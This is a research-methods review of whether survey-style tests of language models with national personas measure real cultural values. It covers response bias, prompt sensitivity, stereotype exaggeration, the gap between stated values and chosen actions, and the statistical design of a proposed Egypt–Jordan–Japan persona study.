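Nobody can observe individualism directly, so nobody can check a score against a person's true level of it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing scores against the predictions of a theory. A theory of individualism predicts how high scorers will behave, which groups will score higher and which other tests will give similar results. Cronbach and Meehl called these linked predictions a nomological network. Each prediction that holds makes it more reasonable to treat the score as a measure of individualism. If one fails, the test, the theory or the experiment is at fault. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls for the same kind of evidence before researchers attribute psychological traits to language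 models.

Repeating a question provides very little evidence that a model has stable values. Four of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10. That could reflect acceptance, but it could also come from training to avoid offence or from a tendency to choose the top of the scale. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore describe their noise-to-signal ratio as a check on reliability, which a model could pass on every question even if its answers had nothing to do with culture.

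A habit of answering in one way can even make a questionnaire look more reliable. Suppose model A answers 4 to every statement on a five-point agreement scale, and model B always answers 2. Some questionnaires include reverse-worded statements, such as "I avoid risks" alongside "I enjoy risks". Researchers flip the scores on those statements, so a 4 becomes a 2.

| | Four statements in the same direction | Two in each direction |
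|---|---|---|
| Model A, always 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Model B, always 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The first questionnaire finds a large and perfectly consistent difference between the models. The second finds none.

*GYROval* summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Among people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as expected when the statements contradict each other. Among models, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite too. Cronbach's alpha, the reliability measure introduced earlier, was 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires worded in one direction and fell to zero or below on balanced ones. Response habits explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

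These figures come from comparing models with one another, without national personas. Hofstede's formulas partly protect against such habits by subtracting one answer from another, but a single World Values Survey question offers no protection.

### Are the answers a product of the test?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask. Their best evidence is that GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when the model could choose "no preference".

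Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to characterise a model. Five models answered Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, with each model covering a different 13. The researchers sorted the countries into groups using all six dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller set. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same happened with the published human scores, so the result reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than the models. Some of the groups may also have separated models instead of cultures, because no two models answered for the same country.

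*STONIC* (2026) made a stricter comparison by putting 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three forms: endorsing a statement, choosing between options, and writing freely. It keeps each model's three value profiles separate because the results did not justify combining them. According to *GYROval*, the typical correlation between a model's ranking of ten values on a standard questionnaire and its ranking in free text was only 0.04. The questionnaire and the free-text task used different items, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a model's questionnaire profile was almost no use for predicting the values in its writing.

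*GYROval*, however, reports that models mostly keep their order when the test changes, which suggests that the test alone does not produce their answers. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible actions, one closer to each end of a cultural axis, and a model's score is the share of its choices at one end. The researchers ranked twenty models, eleven of which also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the rankings agreed significantly better than chance across topics, roles, languages and temperatures.

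This is evidence that each model has some stable tendency, though it may not be a value. Each scenario always listed its options in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically, the action that raised the score came second. A model that simply preferred second options would therefore rank high on every topic and in both languages. A pilot test found no substantial order effect, but the researchers did not keep its details. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

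### Does context select among many perspectives?

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a model holds many perspectives at once because it learns from texts by people with very different values. They therefore reject comparing a model with a single person. In their view, every prompt selects one of these perspectives. On this view no prompt is neutral, so a baseline answer is just the model's answer in one particular context.

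Researchers tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on Hofstede's questionnaire and on one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures ten personal values such as benevolence, tradition and power. Before the questions, the model had a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In other tests, it read an encyclopedia paragraph about a type of music, or the questions were formatted as computer code. Changing either the conversation topic or the text format significantly shifted the model's scores on all ten personal values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. The paragraphs about music shifted its scores on nine of the ten values and four of the six dimensions.

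Kovač and colleagues repeated each test with 50 orders of the options, so even small shifts could be statistically significant. To judge the size of the shifts, they compared them with human data and found that many were bigger than the changes people undergo over years.

In a second experiment, they told 16 models outright which values to hold and measured

controllability = average score on the requested values − average score on the others

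with every score between 0 and 1. The best result was 0.68 on Schwartz's questionnaire but only 0.28 on Hofstede's. A model instructed to be highly individualist thus moved only a little way in that direction on the questionnaire that many national persona studies use.

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of stability. The first is whether personas keep their order on a value, for instance whether the characters who are most benevolent after a chat about chess are also the most benevolent after a joke. For national personas, this corresponds to a stable difference between countries. The second is whether a single respondent ranks the ten values in the same order each time. Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from January 2024 or earlier, using characters from Tolkien's novels and real people from various countries as personas. For comparison,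 they took human figures from studies that questioned the same people again after two or eight years.

| Correlation between occasions | Most stable model | People, ages 10 to 12 | People, ages 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of personas or people on a value | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Order of values within one respondent | 0.84 (no persona) | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The comparison favours the models because the people had years to change between tests, while only the conversation changed for the models. The personas' lower score is therefore meaningful evidence of instability, but the score of 0.84 does not show that a model is more stable than a person.

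Longer conversations widened the gap between the two kinds of stability. In Mixtral, the most stable model with fictional characters, the correlation for the order of personas fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43. The order of values within each persona stayed about as stable as before, but the characters were drifting towards one shared profile.

That drift only partly fits the idea of many perspectives. Context does change the answers, but the model keeps returning to one profile, like a default. Kovač and colleagues suspect that this comes from training models to act as assistants. If national personas drift in the same way, an Egyptian and a Japanese persona would grow more alike over a long interview, even if neither contradicted itself.

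Context still affects newer models, but some much more than others. *GYROval* varied whether the model advised someone, acted itself, chose on someone's behalf or judged another person's behaviour. On one of the two axes, changing the role shifted the most sensitive model 6.5 times as far as the least sensitive one. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) keeps the idea of superposition but drops any suggestion of inner beliefs, and treats cultural patterns as regularities in behaviour that come from training and use. This description is safer, but it predicts little until someone specifies which contexts produce which regularities.

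### Are large models consistent after all?

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more stability than most earlier work. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations into four languages, about 8,000 in all. They tested mainly large models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, and compared them with 165 people. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when all versions of a question get the same answer, and about 0.46 when a model says yes to half of them and no to the rest.

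On related questions about American topics, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Llama 3's score varied widely by topic. It was close to 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, near the maximum, on euthanasia. Models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones. Some inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can oppose it morally and still want it to be legal.

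A tendency to answer yes could produce part of this pattern. On uncontroversial American topics, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the questions, compared with 65% on controversial ones. A model that always answered yes would therefore look consistent about Thanksgiving and inconsistent about euthanasia, even if it had no view on either. But this tendency would not explain why models were also more consistent across paraphrases of the same question when the topic was uncontroversial, so the difference between topics is probably partly real.

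The measure also favours models that have no clear answer. For models, Moore and colleagues used the probability of each answer option, but they counted each human answer as a full yes or no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% every time therefore scores a perfect 0, although its written answers would vary almost as much as coin flips. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the answers of models without assistant training were spread almost evenly across the options, which may be why such models looked more consistent on this measure, and equally consistent on every topic.

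More recent results support a limited form of consistency. Kamal and colleagues found that models gave their most common answer in 78.7% of versions of value questions and 84.9% of versions of factual ones. Without the tests of option order, whose scoring is doubtful, the figures rise to about 86% and 91%. Replacing words with synonyms produced almost the same consistency for both types of question (93.3% and 93.8%). Most of the gap came from layout and answer labels. Kamal and colleagues still warn against treating one answer as a stable belief, because value questions, unlike factual ones, have no correct answer for a model to rely on when the format changes.

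Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. A model could, for example, answer questions about euthanasia consistently because it learned a standard reply.

### Do personas express knowledge about countries, or stereotypes?

A model playing an Egyptian may be drawing on what it has learned about Egyptians. That is fine for simulating a survey if the information is accurate. But if country persona prompts only drew out this information, forecasting prompts should give the same results. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, forecasting did better for three of four models, so playing a role must lose some of the information or mix it with something else.

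A stereotype exaggerates a difference that may be real. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this exaggeration. They calculate how far each country's spread of answers lies from the average spread of all the countries, then take

preservation = average divergence among simulated countries / average divergence among real countries

A value of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. The study gave four open models six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a personality test for three, with 300 simulated respondents per country.

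| Persona description | Preservation | Rough size of the gaps, human = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth and residence only | 184% to 501% | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Short persona expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Detailed profile of traits, beliefs and habits | 14% to 59% | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The last column is the square root of the middle one, because this kind of divergence grows roughly with the square of a gap. In a check by Chae and colleagues, moving every country's real answers 50% further from the average raised preservation to between 231% and 254%. A score of 501% therefore corresponds to gaps a little over twice the human size, not five times.

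Country-only personas exaggerated the differences between countries in every model and on both surveys. Stereotypes are a plausible cause, but too little variety in the answers within each country would have a similar effect. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes, a model that gives every respondent their country's majority answer gets both majorities right but turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100.

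The detailed profiles instead shrank the differences between countries, probably because their traits came from a fixed list that took no account of the country. Simulated Indians and Germans therefore received much the same mix of personalities and beliefs. Even so, these profiles matched the human answers best in most of the tests. Ordinary measures of fit are barely affected by the loss of country differences. Erasing every difference between the real countries' World Values Survey answers would add an error only about 9% as large as the models' typical error. A study could therefore improve its match with each country while the differences between countries shrink.

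The preservation measure ignores direction, so it could stay at 100% even if the simulated Kenyans and Germans swapped places. But it does show that the same model can exaggerate or shrink the same contrast depending on how the researcher describes the respondent, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed picture of each country's values.

### Do stated values predict choices?

If a model's answers reflect values, they should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this across countries. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as Nigeria with health, and for each pair asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one opposing it. For "social power" in health, one action was to choose the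 family's doctor and make sure everyone followed the recommendation. Shen and colleagues averaged the results over eight wordings of each task.

The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases per model. If the two answers were unrelated and each favoured the value three quarters of the time, about 37.5% would conflict, so stated values did carry information about choices. Shen and colleagues emphasise a different score, F1, which suggests a much larger gap:

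F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

where b is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both tasks and m is the number of conflicts. The most common result, accepting the value both times, doesn't count at all.

| Model | F1, North America, Europe and Australia | F1, Asia and Africa | Accepted value, acted against it | Rejected value, acted on it | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.52 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
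| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.46 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.38 | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

Every model has a lower average F1 for the six Asian and African countries. This may mean that stated values predict choices less well there, but F1 can also fall when a model rejects fewer values, even if the number of conflicts stays the same. In 1,000 cases with 150 conflicts, F1 is 0.57 if the model rejects the value in both its statement and its choice in 100 cases, and 0.40 if it does so in 50. In the table, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly fewer conflicts than GPT-4o-mini but a much lower F1. The share of conflicts in each country would show which explanation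 is right, but the paper's main results do not include it.

Models also differ in how their stated values conflict with their chosen actions. GPT-3.5 almost never accepted a value and then acted against it, but it often rejected one and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 mostly did the reverse. Either hypocrisy on particular values or a general preference for one kind of action could explain this.

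Some of the conflicts between a model's stated values and its chosen actions may not be real. In one example, a model accepted loyalty and then chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support", but a loyal person could do the same. Annotators from the relevant cultures judged 88% of a sample of actions correct, so faulty actions may account for a good part of the conflict rate, which is near 15%. The model also picks each action from a pair of sentences, which is closer to answering another survey question than to behaviour.

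Kovač and colleagues used a more concrete task, in which fictional characters decided how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give a beggar. In the most stable models, as expected, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. But every correlation was weaker than 0.3, so each stated value accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in giving.

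Research on personality traits since 2025 has also mostly found weak links between how models describe themselves and how they behave, though these studies did not use national personas. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models describe their traits stably, but these descriptions do not consistently predict what the models do in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for 25 models, even with scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements closely.

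Models' self-reports could differ from their behaviour because human trait names don't fit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving five traits from models' own behaviour. When 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing, their ratings matched the models' self-reports only for verbosity.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. When the questions were detailed and the model completed the questionnaire and the task in one session, its answers predicted its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but hardly changed for two other tasks, one of them on honesty. Earlier answers in a session can influence later ones, so the links that remained across separate sessions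 are better evidence of a lasting disposition. The difference between tasks also suggests that stability should be assessed separately for each trait and task.

### People change their answers too

People's answers also change with question wording and order. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The participants in Moore and colleagues' study were less consistent than Llama 3 on related questions. If we disqualified respondents for any change of answer, human surveys would fail too.

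Researchers can interpret human surveys because they know much more about where the answers come from than they do with a model. Each respondent is one person from a known population, who exists before and after the interview. If a confusing question leads some people to answer too high and others too low, many of these errors cancel out in a large sample. The 300 simulated Kenyans in a persona study all come from one model, so they can all make the same error, as Helm and Priebe found with their simulated shoppers.

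Survey organisations can also test a question on the kind of people who will answer it, and researchers can check whether it means the same thing in different countries, though this work is unfinished. *GYROval* describes an analysis by Sokolov of an index of emancipative values built from World Values Survey questions. In that analysis, only the index's questions on matters such as abortion measured the same thing across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and several other researchers consider that test too strict. A question that passes such tests with people would still need a separate test on models.

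*Measuring the Machine* (2026) presents its World Values Survey benchmark as a way to compare a model's answers with human ones. This requires comparable questions and careful scoring, but it does not require the model to hold any values.

Researchers can also check human answers against behaviour outside the survey. For example, they can compare what Egyptians say about religion with how often they pray or attend a mosque. An Egyptian persona does neither, so researchers can only ask it more questions or give it an invented task. They can compare its answers with the behaviour of real Egyptians, but that tests how well the model portrays Egypt, not whether it has stable values of its own.

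## How can a study of national personas be designed to withstand these effects?

A study of how well a model portrays several countries has to vary the format deliberately, so that researchers can separate the effect of format from the effect of country.

### A study of three countries

A study could test whether a model can tell Egypt, Jordan and Japan apart. A broad stereotype may be enough to separate Egypt from Japan, but separating Egypt from Jordan takes more detailed information. This test is harder than the JEV audit, which compared only Saudi Arabia and the United States. The study could also include a fourth, placebo persona that replaces the country with an irrelevant detail, such as a house number.

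| Factor | Levels | What it lets the researcher conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Egypt, Jordan, Japan, placebo | Whether naming a country does more than adding any detail |
| Question | 20 from the World Values Survey | Whether a country difference extends beyond one topic |
| Option order | Original and reversed, with each option keeping its number | Whether the difference depends on position bias |
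| Instruction wording | 3 paraphrases | Whether it depends on how the researcher writes |
| Answer format | A number alone, or short reasons and then a number | Whether it depends on the form of the answer |
| Repeat | 5 | How much the answers vary by chance |

Every level of each factor appears with every level of the others, which gives 4 × 20 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 960 different prompts. With five repeats, that makes 4,800 calls per model, or 24,000 calls for five models. Using more than one model is worthwhile because the choice of model can change the result. In the simulated shopping survey by Helm and Priebe, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers over boots, while a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots.

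The researcher paraphrases only the instruction around the survey question. The question itself keeps its original wording, because that is what people in the three countries answered. The researcher also leaves out questions that interviewers did not ask in all three countries, such as the one about homosexuality.

Both answer formats show the scale, so each can be tested with both option orders. A free-text question has no options to reverse, and adding it as a third format would take 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 more prompts and 1,200 more calls, plus a way to score the written answers.

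The temperature should be above 0 and stay the same throughout the study, because repeating a prompt at 0 reveals little about chance variation. Lowering the temperature can also reduce accuracy. In tests by Abels and colleagues, it made predictions of countries' average answers worse with every kind of prompt.

The researcher converts all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one country's answer from another's under the same order, paraphrase and format. Each question then yields 12 differences between Egypt and Japan, one for each combination, which the researcher can compare with the human difference. If the human difference is 0.30 and the 12 differences run from 0.20 to 0.40, the result holds across the combinations. If they run from −0.10 to 0.50, their average could still be 0.30, but a study using only one combination could have reported a difference as low as −0.10 or as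 high as 0.50.

Using the same paraphrase for both countries cancels only part of the wording noise. In the nine models for which Helm and Priebe could estimate the shared portion, 9% to 48% of the variance caused by paraphrasing was common to all the shoppers. If national personas behave similarly, at least half of that variance would remain.

### What counts as one observation

Calling a model five times is like asking one Egyptian the same question five times. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated calls as independent participants exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

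A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. The study yields 20 × 12 × 5 = 1,200 paired differences between Egypt and Japan. The uncertainty of their average is roughly

variance of the average = a²/Q + b²/P + c²/n

where Q is the number of questions, P the number of paraphrases and n the number of paired differences. The letters a, b and c stand for how much the country difference varies between questions, between paraphrases and between repeats. Suppose they are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then 0.053. Treating all 1,200 differences as independent would give 0.007, so the confidence interval would be about eight times too narrow.

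The same formula shows where extra calls help.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 3 paraphrases, 5 repeats | 4,800 | 0.053 |
| The same with 10 repeats | 9,600 | 0.053 |
| The same with 6 paraphrases | 9,600 | 0.049 |
| The same with 40 questions | 9,600 | 0.043 |
| The same with 1 repeat | 960 | 0.054 |
| 20 questions, 6 paraphrases, 2 repeats | 3,840 | 0.049 |

Repeating the same prompt more times reduces only the smallest source of uncertainty. The unit of analysis is the question if the researcher wants to generalise to other value questions, and the paraphrase if the claim concerns only these 20 questions. Two related questions, such as those about trust in parliament and trust in the government, provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such groups. These treat a group as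 a single observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated.

Helm and Priebe propose a test that uses paraphrases as the units. To compare two countries, a researcher would calculate the average difference between them for each paraphrase, then average those differences. A program would then randomly flip the sign of each paraphrase's difference, as if the two countries had swapped labels, and recalculate the overall average, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as the original. In the shopping survey, with fifty personas and no real difference, this test gave a false positive in at most 8% of runs, close to the intended 5%.

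With three paraphrases, this test cannot give a significant result. There are only 2³ = 8 ways to assign the signs, and two of them always produce an average as extreme as the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below 25%. With six paraphrases, the minimum is 2/64, or about 3%, which occurs only if all six differences have the same sign. The last design in the table is therefore better than the original plan, and it needs fewer calls.

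Helm and Priebe also found that adding paraphrases was a better use of calls than adding repeats. With fifty personas and five paraphrases, their 14-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a significant preference between sneakers and boots in 49% of runs, whether they used five repeats or twenty. With twenty paraphrases and five repeats, it did so in every run. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of paraphrases, because with only five of them the exact p-value cannot fall below 6.25%. Those runs could reach significance only because the program tried a random sample of sign patterns rather than all of them.

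A study still needs more than one reply to each prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that, with one reply per prompt, researchers can mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt.

### Weighing the published recommendations

*Randomness, Not Representation* recommends that researchers preregister their studies by publishing their prompts and analysis plan before collecting answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much results can depend on the choices this would fix in advance. Cummins simulated the answers of 85 people using 252 combinations of model, sampling settings, personal details and ways of grouping the questions. Combinations that did well on one measure, such as ranking the people correctly, often did badly on another. When Cummins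 reanalysed an earlier study with 66 combinations, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Neither test compared countries, but national persona studies involve the same kinds of choices.

Researchers can preregister a poor choice. A single format can mislead, as the masculinity scores in the JEV audit show, so the preregistered plan should include several formats and state how the researcher will combine them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* adds that researchers should name a few main comparisons in advance, correct for testing more than one, and disclose the wordings they tried and abandoned.

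It is also hard to prove that a plan was written before the data were collected, because a researcher can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Publishing the plan and then applying it to a model released later is a stronger check.

Khan and colleagues also recommend red-teaming, in which someone deliberately tries to overturn the result, as they did with GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. But the study of Egypt, Jordan and Japan contains 20 × 3 × 12 = 720 country differences, one for each question, pair of countries and format. Egypt and Jordan will be nearly equal on some questions, so a critic will find reversals. Researchers should state in the plan which reversals would count against the main claim, such as a reversal of the average difference across all questions, if it recurs in a new set of calls.

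Nguyen and Ahmad sensibly recommend showing the uncertainty around every position on the cultural map, and fixing the system prompt in advance while testing at least one alternative. They also recommend excluding questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 before drawing conclusions about culture, but this would remove a median of four of the ten map questions per model. It would leave Yi-6B with only one question, which is too few to determine a position on two axes.

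Dropping questions after seeing the answers changes what the study measures. Each model would lose different questions, so two models' positions would no longer be comparable. The study would also drop national pride for 7 of the 11 models with a valid ratio and abortion for 6 of 11, but the qualities children should learn for only 3 of 12, so the remaining questionnaire would often have fewer contested topics. Because the ratio depends on how much the tested models differ from one another, adding another model could bring a dropped question back.

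A researcher can avoid these problems by screening questions in a pilot with separate prompts, then using the same list for every model and country. If a question turns out to be noisy in the main study, the researcher should keep it, with a wide margin of error, and can report the result with and without it.

Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting consistency separately for each type of prompt change. Their results support this, since models answered value questions much less consistently when the layout changed (74.3%) than when only synonyms changed. Separate scores also let readers set aside the doubtful ones for option order. Studies of national personas should also report the country difference for each type of change.

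### Two proposed remedies

Abels and colleagues try to make personas more accurate by building each one from a real survey respondent's answers to the ten map questions. A language model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", worded to discourage unwarranted guesses about the person's other views. The tested model then answers new questions as that person. The researchers estimate the country's answers by averaging the model's probabilities for each option over many such personas.

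The test covered 35 other World Values Survey questions, ten countries and 12 models. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted average answers better than country persona prompts did. The largest gains were for countries that models usually portray poorly, such as Ghana. Personas based on age, gender and similar details did worse, and a fairly small number of value personas gave most of the benefit.

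The simulated answers still varied less than people's, so Abels and colleagues added a correction that spreads them out without changing the average:

new probability of option k ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

Here p is the option's original probability, T is the temperature, and a program computes the β that keeps the average fixed. In the earlier three-point example at a temperature of 2, the correction changes the probabilities to about 61%, 28% and 11%. This keeps the average at 1.5, whereas without the correction it would be 1.72.

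Much of the information behind these gains comes from Ghanaian respondents, and adding the nationality to their value personas made only a modest difference. The gains therefore do not show that the models know more about Ghana than other studies suggested. Some test questions are also close to the answers used to build the personas. For example, the importance of religion is much easier to predict from a persona that includes the importance of God. However, the improvement covered a wide range of questions, so this overlap is unlikely to explain all of it.

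Abels and colleagues tested 14 wordings of the instruction for country persona prompts, including one that asked for a prediction and one that told the model to be decisive. The wording had only a modest effect on accuracy. But they asked for a single whole number in every prompt and did not test reversed scales or free-text answers, so their results don't show whether value personas keep their advantage when the answer format changes.

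The second remedy is to have a program write the country prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a tool called DSPy. One language model proposes instructions, and the program keeps those that bring the tested model closest to the human positions on the cultural map. The researchers tuned the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the other 20%, rotating until every country had been in the test group.

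They tried two search methods, each with a small and a large model proposing the instructions. The best combination improved on a handwritten country prompt for all five open models except Llama 3.3. All four combinations helped Llama 4, but only the best one consistently helped Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models. The personas for some countries moved further from the human positions.

With the larger GPT-OSS model, the optimised prompt reduced the distance by 4.289 map units for Jordan and 0.142 for the United States, compared with a prompt that names no country. The reduction for Jordan therefore includes the benefit of simply naming the country. In the study by Tao and colleagues, a handwritten persona reduced GPT-4o's error for Jordan by 3.74 units. The models differ, but this suggests that optimisation may account for only a small part of the 4.289-unit reduction.

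Eren and colleagues tested their program's instructions on countries that had not been used for tuning, but with the same ten questions, in English and with the same answer formats. An instruction could therefore succeed by pushing those ten answers in a useful direction without improving the portrayal of a country on other questions. The study also does not test reversed options or free-text answers, and tuning a prompt to one format could make it more dependent on that format.

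The study of Egypt, Jordan and Japan could test either remedy. A second version of each country's persona, built with the new method, would add 720 prompts and 3,600 calls to the original plan. The remedy would pass if it brought the differences between countries closer to those between human respondents, in both option orders and both answer formats, on questions not used to build it.

### Reading a claim that a model resembles a country

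A published claim that "model M resembles country C" may describe the model's baseline answers or its answers under a country persona prompt. In either case, a reader should look for the following:

- The distance to other countries as well as to C. Some country is always the nearest, and another may be almost as close, as Finland and Andorra were for GPT-4o.
- For a persona, evidence that it matches C better than a placebo or another country's persona does.
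- Separate results for each option order, wording and answer format, including any that point the other way.
- A margin of error based on questions or paraphrases. A claim based on "10,000 responses" may rest on ten questions and one prompt.
- The number of missing answers for each question, country and language, and what the researchers did with them.
- Confirmation that the researchers did not choose the prompt or drop questions after seeing how well the answers matched C.
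- The exact model version and the date of the test, because a company can update a model without changing its name.
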